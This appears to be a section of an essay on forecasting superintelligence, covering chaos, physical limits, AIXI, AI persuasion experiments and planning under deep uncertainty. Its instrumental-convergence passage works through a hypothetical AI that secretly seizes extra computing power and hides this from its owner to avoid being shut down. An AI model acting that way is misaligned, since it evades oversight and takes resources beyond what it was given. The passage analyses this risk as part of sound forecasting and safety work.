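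The result of a contest is hardest to predict when the players are equally strong, as a person and a human-level machine would be. If the machine is far stronger, it will almost certainly win. The forecaster doesn't need to know exactly how much stronger it is, since raising its advantage from 800 to 1,200 Elo points adds less than one percentage point to its expected score.

*Vingean uncertainty* explains this combination of ignorance and confidence with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose you give a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You then have the same expectations about each program's next move, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play badly. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should become more confident that it will win, because it has probably found something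 you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a mistake.

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you can predict that you will reach the airport, because you know that your friend wants to get there and knows the way. A reader's comment on the essay adds that this isn't mysterious, since you can also predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on.

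### What chess leaves out

These forecasts all depend on knowing the goal. A chess program's goal is checkmate, but Yampolskiy points out that a real system's goal may be as vague as making the world better. He adds that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, most with harmful side effects. A passenger who knows only that the driver wants to reach the airport can't tell whether the driver will run a red light. A chess player can sacrifice nearly all her pieces and still win, but people who ask a machine to end a disease also care about the harm it does in the process.

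Chess also gives both players the same pieces. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that even an infinitely intelligent Go player limited to legal moves would lose to an average player who started with enough extra stones. A superintelligence that controlled one computer and had no money might be in a similar position. But nobody has a complete list of the moves available in the real world, so the machine might find a way to gain resources that nobody had thought to block.

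Finally, much of what people want from a superintelligence is not a contest. Even if we had ratings for scientific research, the formula could predict who would win a race to cure a cancer, but not whether either side would find a cure.

Yampolskiy quotes a comment on Vinge's essay in which Bostrom doubted that the future after the singularity would be unpredictable. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, economists might be able to predict some of their behaviour. He also suggested that superintelligences would use advanced technology to arrange the world to suit their values, so anyone who could work out those values could roughly predict the result. For this last prediction, the difficulty is in working out the machine's values rather than its abilities.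 Knowing its builders doesn't help much with that if they can't reliably give it the values they intend.

### Physical and computational limits

Forecasters can also consider what no mind could do. Genewein and colleagues observe that extrapolating from today's systems might miss how different a superintelligence would be, while theoretical limits apply to it however it works. They conclude that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. The table illustrates the kinds of limits they list.

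| Source of the limit | Something no superintelligence could do | Something the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | Learn of an event on Mars less than three minutes after it happens | Run Mars through local copies of itself |
| Energy needed for computation | Erase unlimited information with a fixed power supply | Compute far more efficiently than today's chips |
| Computational complexity | Solve every case of some kinds of problem in a practical time, if standard conjectures hold | Solve most of the cases people care about |
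| Logic | Write a program that decides correctly whether any given program will ever stop | Decide it for many particular programs |
| Real time | See the ten-year effects of a drug after one year, if no simulation is good enough | Find a test that predicts those effects early |
| Limited observation | Know the exact state of the atmosphere | Measure it much better than people do |

Such limits can be precise but of little use to a forecaster. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a data centre with a one-gigawatt supply could erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. How many minds it could run depends on how much computation a mind takes. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) collects estimates for simulating a human brain. Those that model it neuron by neuron go up to about 10^17 calculations a second. If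 each calculation erased 1,000 bits, the data centre could run about 3.5 billion such brains. But one estimate, for modelling the random motion of molecules, is 10^43 calculations a second, which is too many for the data centre to run even one brain.

Limits from computational complexity usually concern the worst case. A delivery driver who has to visit 60 towns and return to the first has about 7 × 10^79 possible routes, far too many for any computer to check one by one. Yet existing programs find the shortest route through many more towns by ruling out huge numbers of bad routes at once. Many of these limits are also unproved. If either of the candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is correct, some problems are easier than computer scientists have assumed.

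Even established laws of nature could have loopholes. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people would do in the twentieth, and that we have little reason to think we are the first generation to know the real laws. But we already understand some areas very well. Chemists can be confident, for instance, that nobody will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests that a superintelligence would probably refine known physics without overturning it, so its inventions might look familiar. A better aircraft, for example, would still have to generate lift.

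Genewein and colleagues admit that their list of limits does not easily settle whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. These are the capabilities people most want to forecast. The limits rule out impossible feats, but leave open nearly everything between those and the best present technology.

### The pinball argument

Chaos limits prediction in a way that more thinking can't overcome. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially until detailed prediction is impossible. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works out an example with a ball bouncing between three round discs on a flat, frictionless table.

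If the ball arrives slightly off its expected line, it hits the curved edge of the disc at a slightly different angle. The bounce doubles that difference in angle, and the error widens as the ball travels to the next disc. For discs of radius R separated by a distance L:

error after a bounce ≥ (2L/R) × error before it

If the discs have a radius of 2 centimetres and a separation of 5 centimetres, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An initial error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to at least 10^−10 × 5^12 metres, or about 2.4 centimetres, after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it.

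A player who could aim to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of the ball after three or four bounces. Making her aim a million times more precise, to the width of an atom, would let her follow it for fewer than nine more. Quantum physics prevents her from predicting much further, however intelligent she is.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos theory in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* to argue that a superintelligence may not be able to do much better than people at some tasks. People already play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, so nobody can do much better. Other tasks are so hard that no mind can be good at them. Detailed weather forecasts, for example, become worse than historical averages after about ten days. A superintelligence might still predict the statistics of a chaotic system better than people do, although in some systems even the statistics change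 unpredictably.

An obvious difficulty for the pinball argument is that some people play much better than others. AI Impacts explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, which keeps it out of the chaotic parts of the table. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, critics say this undermines the whole argument, because a player who can control the ball does not need to predict it. By their account, professionals can keep one ball in play for days. Another commenter suggests controlling the ball with an electromagnet under the table. A more practical example is the plasma in a fusion reactor. It is extremely chaotic, but fast and fairly simple control systems can hold it in place.

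The critics are right about systems in which the machine can intervene often. Chaos remains a serious limit where the machine can only watch, as with a solar storm, or where it acts once and then has to wait. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI that says something to make you change your tone of voice with the next person you meet, starting a chain of events that ends in factories full of deadly machines. No mind could plan that chain in advance, but an AI that watched what happened and corrected its course every day wouldn't have to. Forecasters should therefore be much more sceptical of predictions that depend on one perfectly calculated act than of those in which the AI can correct its course.

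*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that a crude version of the argument from chaos would also show that humans are impossible, since people plan in the same chaotic world. The open question is how much predictable structure people have yet to discover. Chaos theory can't answer that for medicine or politics, but past scientific progress is a reason to expect that plenty remains.

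### The best possible agent

AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, sets another upper limit. It starts with every computable explanation of its surroundings and gives more weight to simpler ones. As it observes and acts, it updates those weights and chooses the actions with the greatest expected long-term reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that this includes exploring when the information is likely to bring more reward than the agent gives up by exploring.

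Even AIXI has to learn from evidence. Suppose it compares two explanations, one that takes 3 bits to describe and one that takes 10. It initially treats the shorter one as 2^7, or 128, times as likely. If the longer one is true and each observation favours it by a factor of two, AIXI needs seven observations before it assigns them equal probability. Similarly, a superintelligence that had never seen a particular disease could not identify its cause by reasoning alone if the existing evidence fitted several causes equally well.

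AIXI is optimal only on average. A specialist can beat it at a particular task, but no other agent can expect a higher reward across all computable tasks, weighted by simplicity. We therefore know in exact mathematical terms what the best agent would do, though nobody has an equation for the first AGI. This makes the extreme end of machine intelligence unusually well understood, and partly supports the view that it is easier to reason about than the stages leading up to it.

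However, the equation has little practical use because no computer can run AIXI. Genewein and colleagues say that improving simple approximations requires very rapidly growing computing power. A real superintelligence would fall somewhere below the limit, but the theory does not establish how far below. The theory also describes a mind but not its situation, which matters because AIXI in a sealed room with no instruments would accomplish less than a competent engineer with a workshop.

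### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as energy, money, computing power and their own survival. One machine might want to cure malaria and another to prove theorems, but more computers would help both, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. If this is right, forecasters could predict some of what a superintelligence would do without knowing its final goal.

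*Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a giant alien machine. We might not know what the machine was for, but if we saw superconducting cables in it, we could guess that they carried electricity efficiently. From that we could guess that something intelligent had designed the machine for some purpose. Yampolskiy goes further, asserting that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, which he thinks reduce to becoming as intelligent as possible.

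The main objection is that an agent does not always pursue the means that would help it reach its goal. A chess program would win more games on a bigger computer, but it doesn't try to buy one because it considers only chess moves. An AI system might also have a goal that it can achieve within a few hours, or care about staying within its permissions. Even an agent that cares only about its task may find grabbing resources too risky.

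Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of completing a task with the computers its owner has given it. Secretly taking more would raise its chance to 80%, but there is a 30% chance that the owner would notice and shut it down before it finished. Its overall chance of success would then be 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, so it does better by not taking the extra computers.

Defenders reply that these exceptions become less reassuring as AI grows more capable. People want AI systems to carry out long projects in the world, which means giving them more choices than a chess program has. A more capable version of the AI in the example might also hide its actions well enough to cut the risk of discovery to 10%, and taking the computers would then have a 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% chance of success. This reply applies only to an agent that treats its owner's permission as an obstacle, so it doesn't answer the objection that training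 might produce an agent that values permission for its own sake.

Instrumental convergence is therefore best treated as a conditional forecast. If a superintelligence has long-term goals, can act widely and does not care about limits on how it acts, it will probably try to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The forecast becomes stronger as the machine becomes more capable, which is unusual. But it does not cover how the machine would get its resources, how much it would take or whether it would succeed.

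### Are people already near the limit at persuasion?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who question how far AI can exceed human ability, predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, a forecaster could estimate a superintelligence's abilities in those two areas from human ones.

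AI Impacts gives a related reason to expect a low limit on how persuasive a machine could be. Parts of the brain can behave chaotically, with uncertainty about their state growing in less than a second. If this affects how people respond to arguments, a machine could not find the perfect message by testing thousands of them on a simulation of its listener's brain.

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The next table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further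 the AI systems moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's extra effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. No person did better than the AI average in any of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders.

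In a separate experiment where being persuaded cost people money, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come mainly from speed and volume. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

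This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The best people may be close to the limit of what anyone can achieve with a few short messages. But AI doesn't have to write as slowly as people do, so in practice the limit for persuasion by text is clearly above what people reach. The systems also outperformed people without simulating anyone's brain, which suggests that chaos in the brain is a weaker obstacle than AI Impacts supposed. Since they were existing models rather than superintelligences, the limit could be higher still.

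The experiments don't directly test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests, since someone who gives money to a children's charity may be glad to have done so. They also don't show how AI would do in person or on the telephone, where a canvasser's voice and manner could matter more and a large number of facts could matter less.

### Forecasting and long-term plans

Forecasting accuracy is limited because some events are uncertain even to a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, given all the information anyone can obtain. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. One who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, which is only slightly worse. If good human forecasters are usually this close to the best possible estimate, a superintelligence could improve their scores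 only slightly.

The ceiling on accuracy rises if the forecaster has more information. A coin toss is unpredictable to a person watching it, but a robot with a high-speed camera might predict it. If a machine could analyse every public statement in the constituency and work out that the candidate's chance was really 95%, its expected score would be 0.0475. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends on how much useful information people overlook, which nobody knows.

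Tournaments between AI systems and trained forecasters can test the prediction. If AI clearly beat the best human teams on many geopolitical questions, people could not have been near the limit. A tie would be less informative, because both might have reached the limit or both might be missing the same evidence. A single failed forecast doesn't show much either way. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a Mathematical Olympiad gold, which looked bad afterwards. But even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, events given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times.

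Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, whose argument AI Impacts discusses, think performance at long-term planning also has a low ceiling. They think detailed calculation helps most with short-term goals, while long-term success depends on rules of thumb that people already use well. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

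AI Impacts finds this unlikely. Finding good rules of thumb also takes intelligence, and the Swedish data may show only that leaders need other qualities, such as charisma. A small advantage can also be enough, because in a market or an election a superintelligence only needs to be better than its competitors, even if all of them are far from perfect.

### What human abilities tell us about AGI

A forecaster can use human performance as a starting point for predicting what an AGI could do. For an accounts department, she can look at what accountants do, how long it takes them and which mistakes they make. She has no such guide for a machine far more capable than any accountant.

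That advantage is smaller than it seems, because the first AGI will not be equally good at everything. The AI systems that beat the debaters were not generally regarded as superintelligent, but people could not have predicted how persuasive they were by looking at a median person. Yampolskiy also says that a system less capable than people overall could surprise them by searching among options they find hard to consider.

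Human ability sets a minimum for both AGI and superintelligence but doesn't fully describe either. A superintelligence, by definition, can do at least what the best experts can. Forecasts for AGI stay close to the human minimum on the tasks where AI caught up last, while forecasts for superintelligence have to cover everything from slightly better than the best experts to the limits of physics. The range of plausible abilities is wider, and the evidence for choosing among them is weaker, except in contests where the goal and the resources are known.

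Forecasters can still practise on narrow abilities before anyone builds a general superintelligence. Chess programs surpassed people decades ago, and Hackenburg and colleagues have now measured how far AI exceeds people at one kind of persuasion. A forecaster who predicts how far AI will surpass people at negotiation or medical diagnosis, and under which conditions, can find out whether she tends to overestimate or underestimate how far AI can exceed human ability.

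## Stating and using a forecast under deep uncertainty

Forecasts of dates and capabilities depend on a model of how AI develops, and a probability from a wrong model may be badly wrong too. A forecaster who doubts her model needs a way to state that doubt, and the people who use her forecast have to choose a plan before anyone can tell whether the model is right.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

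The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. In a passage that Burgin quotes, Knight's practical test is whether people know how the outcomes are distributed in a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda* explains that Knight needed the distinction for his theory of profit, in which only uncertainty that nobody can measure leaves room for profit. A fire insurer, for example, doesn't know which houses will burn, but it knows roughly how many will, so it can treat the losses as an ordinary cost.

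Neither AGI nor superintelligence passes Knight's test for risk, because there is no group of past cases from which to estimate a probability. Forecasts of some milestones on the way to AGI have come close to passing it. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, correctly predicting that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting AI Progress*).

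Townsend and colleagues (2024) read Knight differently, taking his "true" uncertainty to be about what is possible or impossible and statistical uncertainty to be about what is actually the case. On this reading, the two forecasts differ because the human brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but nothing comparable shows that superintelligence is.

Deep uncertainty, a broader term from policy planning, describes a state in which experts cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or how to value the outcomes. Values matter because two people can accept the same forecast and still want different things done. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues apply the term to AGI and give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security against innovation differently.

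| | What forecasters lack | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Only the result of the individual case | Close for some inputs, such as the growth of computing power | Nothing after AGI comes close |
| Knightian uncertainty | Known odds | Applies to the date | Applies to the date and, on Townsend and colleagues' reading, to whether it is possible |
| Deep uncertainty | Agreement on the model, its inputs or the value of the outcomes | Applies, but new results keep testing the models | Applies, and no results yet test the models of the gap |

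Both forecasts are therefore made under deep uncertainty, which is likely to last longer for superintelligence. More discussion may not resolve it in either case. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured debate.

### One probability, a range, or no number

People who favour always giving a single probability argue that every choice implies one. Suppose a government could spend £1 billion on measures that would prevent £10 billion of damage if superintelligence arrived by 2030. If only money matters, the measures are worth buying when the chance of arrival is above 10%. A minister who refuses to buy them because nobody can know the chance is acting as if it were below 10%. If she later pays £2 billion for other measures that would prevent the same damage, she is acting as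 if it were above 20%. If she had written down a number first, she would have noticed the contradiction and bought the cheaper measures.

Defenders of ranges can reply that her first decision showed only whether her probability was above or below 10%. If the evidence supports anything from 15% to 40%, she should buy the measures, and a more precise figure would not change that. If it supports anything from 3% to 40%, the decision depends on a guess, and she could not tell that from a single figure of 20%.

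A single number also doesn't show how easily the forecast could change. Two forecasters may both say 30%, one because she trusts a model that gives 30%, and the other because he is evenly split between a model that gives 10% and one that gives 50%. If new evidence is four times as likely under his 50% model as under his 10% model, his weight on the 50% model rises from 50% to 80% and his forecast rises to 42%. The fact that a number leaves this out is a good reason to publish how it was reached, but a weak reason to withhold it.

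The researcher Richard Ngo thinks many arguments about AI are really about how much to allow for unknown flaws in one's model. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (Ngo, 2023) contrasts people who report what their model implies with people who first adjust for such flaws. When someone in the first group says "90%", a listener in the second hears absurd overconfidence, and the two then argue about whether anyone can predict the future. Ngo suggests describing the model instead. For example, someone worried about AI could say that she can find almost no believable route to human survival, rather than that everyone will die. A forecaster who wants to give numbers could say 60% yes, 20% no and 20% for possibilities she has not thought of, including that the question is badly posed.

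As an example of such a possibility, Ngo imagines someone 200 years ago guessing whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023. That person could have considered every science then known and still missed computer science. The question "When will superintelligence arrive?" could prove similarly poor if machines remain far above people at some things and below them at others. Ngo would make a smaller allowance for unconsidered possibilities when forecasters have thought about a subject for longer or have made more successful predictions. By that standard, a forecast of the gap between AGI and superintelligence needs a larger allowance than a forecast of AGI.

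Several commenters on Ngo's post objected that people often say "nobody can know" without giving a reason. One of them accepted two kinds of doubt, asking for stronger evidence and showing a specific limit on prediction, but rejected calling a whole subject impossible to forecast because there are too many possibilities. The pinball calculation shows a specific limit, since it specifies how many bounces it takes for prediction to fail and under what conditions.

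Forecasts of the gap are very sensitive to the returns parameter, which nobody has measured for research done without people. This justifies giving a wide range, but not declining to forecast. Someone who rejects every model of the gap and concludes that there is plenty of time has also made a forecast, with less to support it. Another commenter made the related point about risk that doubting a pessimistic model is reassuring only if there are independent grounds for optimism.

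It is probably best to give a number together with the models behind it, and to add a range when a decision depends on where in that range the true value falls.

### Averaging two models of the gap

Genewein and colleagues recommend that forecasters combine several quantitative models, track key indicators and revise the results often. The simplest way to combine models is to take a weighted average of their probabilities.

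Suppose a forecaster has two models of the gap. The fast model has a median of one year and gives an 80% chance that the gap lasts between four months and three years. The slow model has a median of 20 years and gives an 80% chance of between 6.7 and 60 years. Both are lognormal, meaning each forms a bell curve when plotted on a scale where every doubling takes up the same space. She trusts the models equally, so she averages their probabilities for each outcome.

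| Length of the gap | Fast model | Slow model | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 years | 90% | 1% | 46% |
| 3 to 6.7 years | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Over 6.7 years | 1% | 90% | 46% |

The figures are rounded. The mixture's median is about 4.5 years, which falls in the middle row, where the gap is unlikely to end under either model. A government that prepared for a gap of four or five years would therefore be preparing for an unlikely outcome. Averaging the two models' medians gives 10.5 years, which is no better, because a gap that long has less than a 1% chance under the fast model.

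The median is also very sensitive to the weights. It falls to 2.3 years if the forecaster puts 60% on the fast model and rises to 8.8 years if she puts 40% on it. The chance of a gap under three years changes much less, from 55% to 37%. She should therefore report the chances of a short gap and a long gap, and say which model each comes from.

Choosing the weights is harder for the gap between AGI and superintelligence than for AGI. Someone with two models of AGI can check which one better predicted last year's test results and give it more weight. Models of the gap differ most in their predictions about the period after AGI, so those differences can't be tested yet. If three years passed after AGI without superintelligence, the weight on the fast model would fall from 50% to about 9%, but that evidence would come too late for anyone who had to prepare for a short gap.

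Averaging also can't correct an omission that the models share. If both leave out the possibility of an international ban, the mixture will too, whatever weights the forecaster uses.

### Broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues for wide distributions in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years after early 2026, when he was writing.

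Ord gives two reasons for such a wide interval. First, well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that those who disagree with it are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. Second, many of these well-informed people have broad forecasts, even when they are publicly associated with a single year. At the time, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top experts was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

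Ord restates that forecast by presidential term. Kokotajlo's figures gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord imagines a policymaker summarizing the forecast as having no idea when it will happen. He thinks this undersells the forecast but is still a better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

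Disagreement alone does not fully justify a broad forecast, because some of the people who disagree may have better evidence than others. Ord's figures also need updating. He wrote before METR's assessment of Anthropic, after which members of the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028. Ord's interval implies only about a 10% chance of transformative AI by early 2029. These forecasts concern different events, but someone who adopted his distribution in the spring should have asked in November whether it still gave enough weight to the early years.

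Forethought's essay also compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers can't agree on when they entered the cloud, but they all know when they are well above it. If the comparison is right, people may agree more easily that superintelligence has arrived than that AGI has, though this doesn't make the date of superintelligence easier to predict.

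### How reliable the signals are

Sarma and colleagues rate how consistent and independent forecasters' usual signals are, not how accurately those signals predict a date.

| Signal | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | AI needs computing power, but more of it doesn't guarantee more capable AI |
| Investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions differ, and the people who make the forecasts may share biases |
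| Predictable gains from larger models | Medium | The pattern may break when methods or tests change |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and high sensitivity to the inputs |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | No agreement on how quickly the economy would adopt AI |

The high rating for earlier forecasts looks generous because those forecasts are not very independent. The low rating for specific dates is a good reason to give a distribution over years rather than a single year.

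All six signals are about progress towards AGI and its effects. For what happens after AGI, Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI research AI systems perform. They caution that companies may need more automation just to keep up the present pace as progress gets harder. A forecaster who applies the table's high ratings to a forecast of superintelligence would overstate the support for it.

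### Scenarios and signposts

A scenario describes one possible course of events in enough detail to test a plan against it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues class scenario analysis separately from statistical forecasting and expert judgement. Because a scenario is meant for testing plans, it can be useful without a probability. Sarma and colleagues compare scenario analysis with military planning, in which officers prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. In war games held in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they would have.

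Detail makes a scenario more useful for planning but less likely to come true. A scenario with five steps, each 70% likely given the ones before, has a 17% chance of happening. Ord complains that many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction, although it was meant as an illustration. If 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, he expects some people to dismiss everyone who has warned of early arrival.

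Signposts are observations that forecasters agree in advance should change their forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that should make people who expect AGI late reconsider: AI completing software projects that last several weeks without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. By its own index, Anthropic was about halfway to the second signpost in August 2026. The first is harder to assess because METR's current tasks are too short to measure it reliably.

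A useful signpost can move a forecast in either direction. Suppose the forecaster with two models of the gap gives each a 50% weight, and expects some result by next summer with 80% probability if the fast model is right and 20% if the slow one is. Her weight on the fast model rises to 80% if the result appears by then and falls to 20% if it doesn't. Writing down both probabilities beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome outcome.

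Sarma and colleagues are more cautious about trip wires, milestones that would automatically trigger a particular policy. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that their designers expected to remain difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. People also disagree about what a milestone means once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. But if policymakers leave the response open, they may do nothing. A reasonable compromise is to commit in advance to how far a signpost will change the forecast and to a date for reviewing the policy.

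Signposts of approaching AGI have appeared over several years, mostly in public. Signposts that show whether superintelligence will follow soon after AGI could appear inside a company a few months before superintelligence, leaving little time to respond. Sarma and colleagues accept that watching and adjusting may not work if progress is that fast, and conclude that some preparation has to be done in advance.

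### Choosing a plan without agreeing on the date

Experts in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study ranked making forecasts "action-guiding" among the highest priorities for research. One way to do this is to work out how each plan would turn out under each possible arrival date. For example, a government could spend its whole budget on emergency measures that are ready within two years, spend it all on research and training that take a decade to produce results, or split it between the two. The scores below, invented for illustration, show how much good each plan would do on a scale from 0 to 100.

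| Plan | Early arrival | Middle | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Long-term research | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Divided budget | 40 | 55 | 65 |

An option's expected value is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the probability of that arrival date. If early arrival has a 50% chance and the other two dates have 25% each, emergency measures score 45, research scores 40 and the divided budget scores 50. With the middle date fixed at 25%, the divided budget is best as long as the chance of early arrival is between about 37% and 58%. Research is best below that range, and emergency measures are best above it. A forecaster who puts the chance of early arrival at 40 to 55% can therefore recommend the divided budget without narrowing the estimate.

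If her range is 20 to 70%, each plan is best for some values in that range. She could then compare the plans by regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best plan for the date that occurs.

| Plan | Regret if early | Regret if middle | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Long-term research | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Divided budget | 20 | 5 | 35 | 35 |

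The rule of least maximum regret picks the divided budget, which has the smallest number in the last column. Another rule, maximin, picks the plan whose worst result is best. That is also the divided budget, with a worst score of 40, compared with 20 and 0 for the others. According to *Knightian uncertainty*, a paper on decision theory and regulation, maximin is tempting when people can list the outcomes but can't give them probabilities.

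Both rules ignore probabilities, which is a serious weakness when forecasters know something about them. If late arrival had a 98% chance and the others 1% each, research would have an expected score of about 99 and the divided budget about 65, yet both rules would still select the divided budget. They are best used when the credible range is so wide that expected value gives no clear answer. For now, this is more true of the gap between AGI and superintelligence than of the date of AGI.

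The tables also assume that the arrival date is outside the government's control. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts affect what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. A forecast of early superintelligence could attract investment that brings it closer, or persuade governments to delay it. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to say how the odds would change under different policies. They argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because forecasts don't show how a decision would affect the outcome. For example, a minister who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether she could do anything to reduce that to 10%.

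### Preparing for early and late arrival

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is an example of a plan that doesn't depend on a date. The company's researchers are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, made up of safety measures the company could put in place quickly if necessary. Some other methods might eventually offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. The researchers accept rougher methods, such as monitoring AI systems and restricting what they can access, because these fit the way companies already build AI.

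The approach depends more on how capable AI becomes. It covers systems up to the 99th percentile of skilled adults and leaves new risks from superintelligence to future work. It also assumes that capabilities will not jump suddenly while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually, so that the company can test its methods on each generation of AI before the next. The researchers allow for very fast progress in calendar time, in which case they expect AI to take over more of the safety work. However, if superintelligence came only a few months after human-level AI, people and AI would have only those months to do the postponed work on it.

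After METR's November report, Zvi Mowshowitz argued for preparing for superintelligence to arrive either in 2027 or later. He thought AI that could take over AI research had a somewhat less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence that year as the expected case. He wrote that a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time than that, or if it fails when the decisive events come later. He had seen no plan that would make superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well, so he wanted more time. In the terms of the table, he thinks every plan he has seen scores badly in the "early" column, which makes delaying superintelligence more valuable than choosing among them.

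Forethought's essay warns against two easier responses. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen only when it is too late for anything but crude emergency action.

Critics of hedging object that preparing for everything spreads effort too thin, and they can be right. The divided budget did well in the example because half the money bought more than half the benefit. If half-funded projects mostly failed, the divided budget might score 20, 30 and 35. Its largest regret would then be 65, worse than for research alone, and with a 50% chance of early arrival it would have the lowest expected value of the three. Sarma and colleagues add that money spent on speculative dangers cannot be spent on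 present ones, and that hasty regulation can favour large companies over new ones.

A single investment can be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. For example, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments invest in technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and ways of tracking their progress. Ord argues that a community can also hedge even if its members specialise. One organisation can work only on emergency measures while another trains researchers, so neither has to split its budget.

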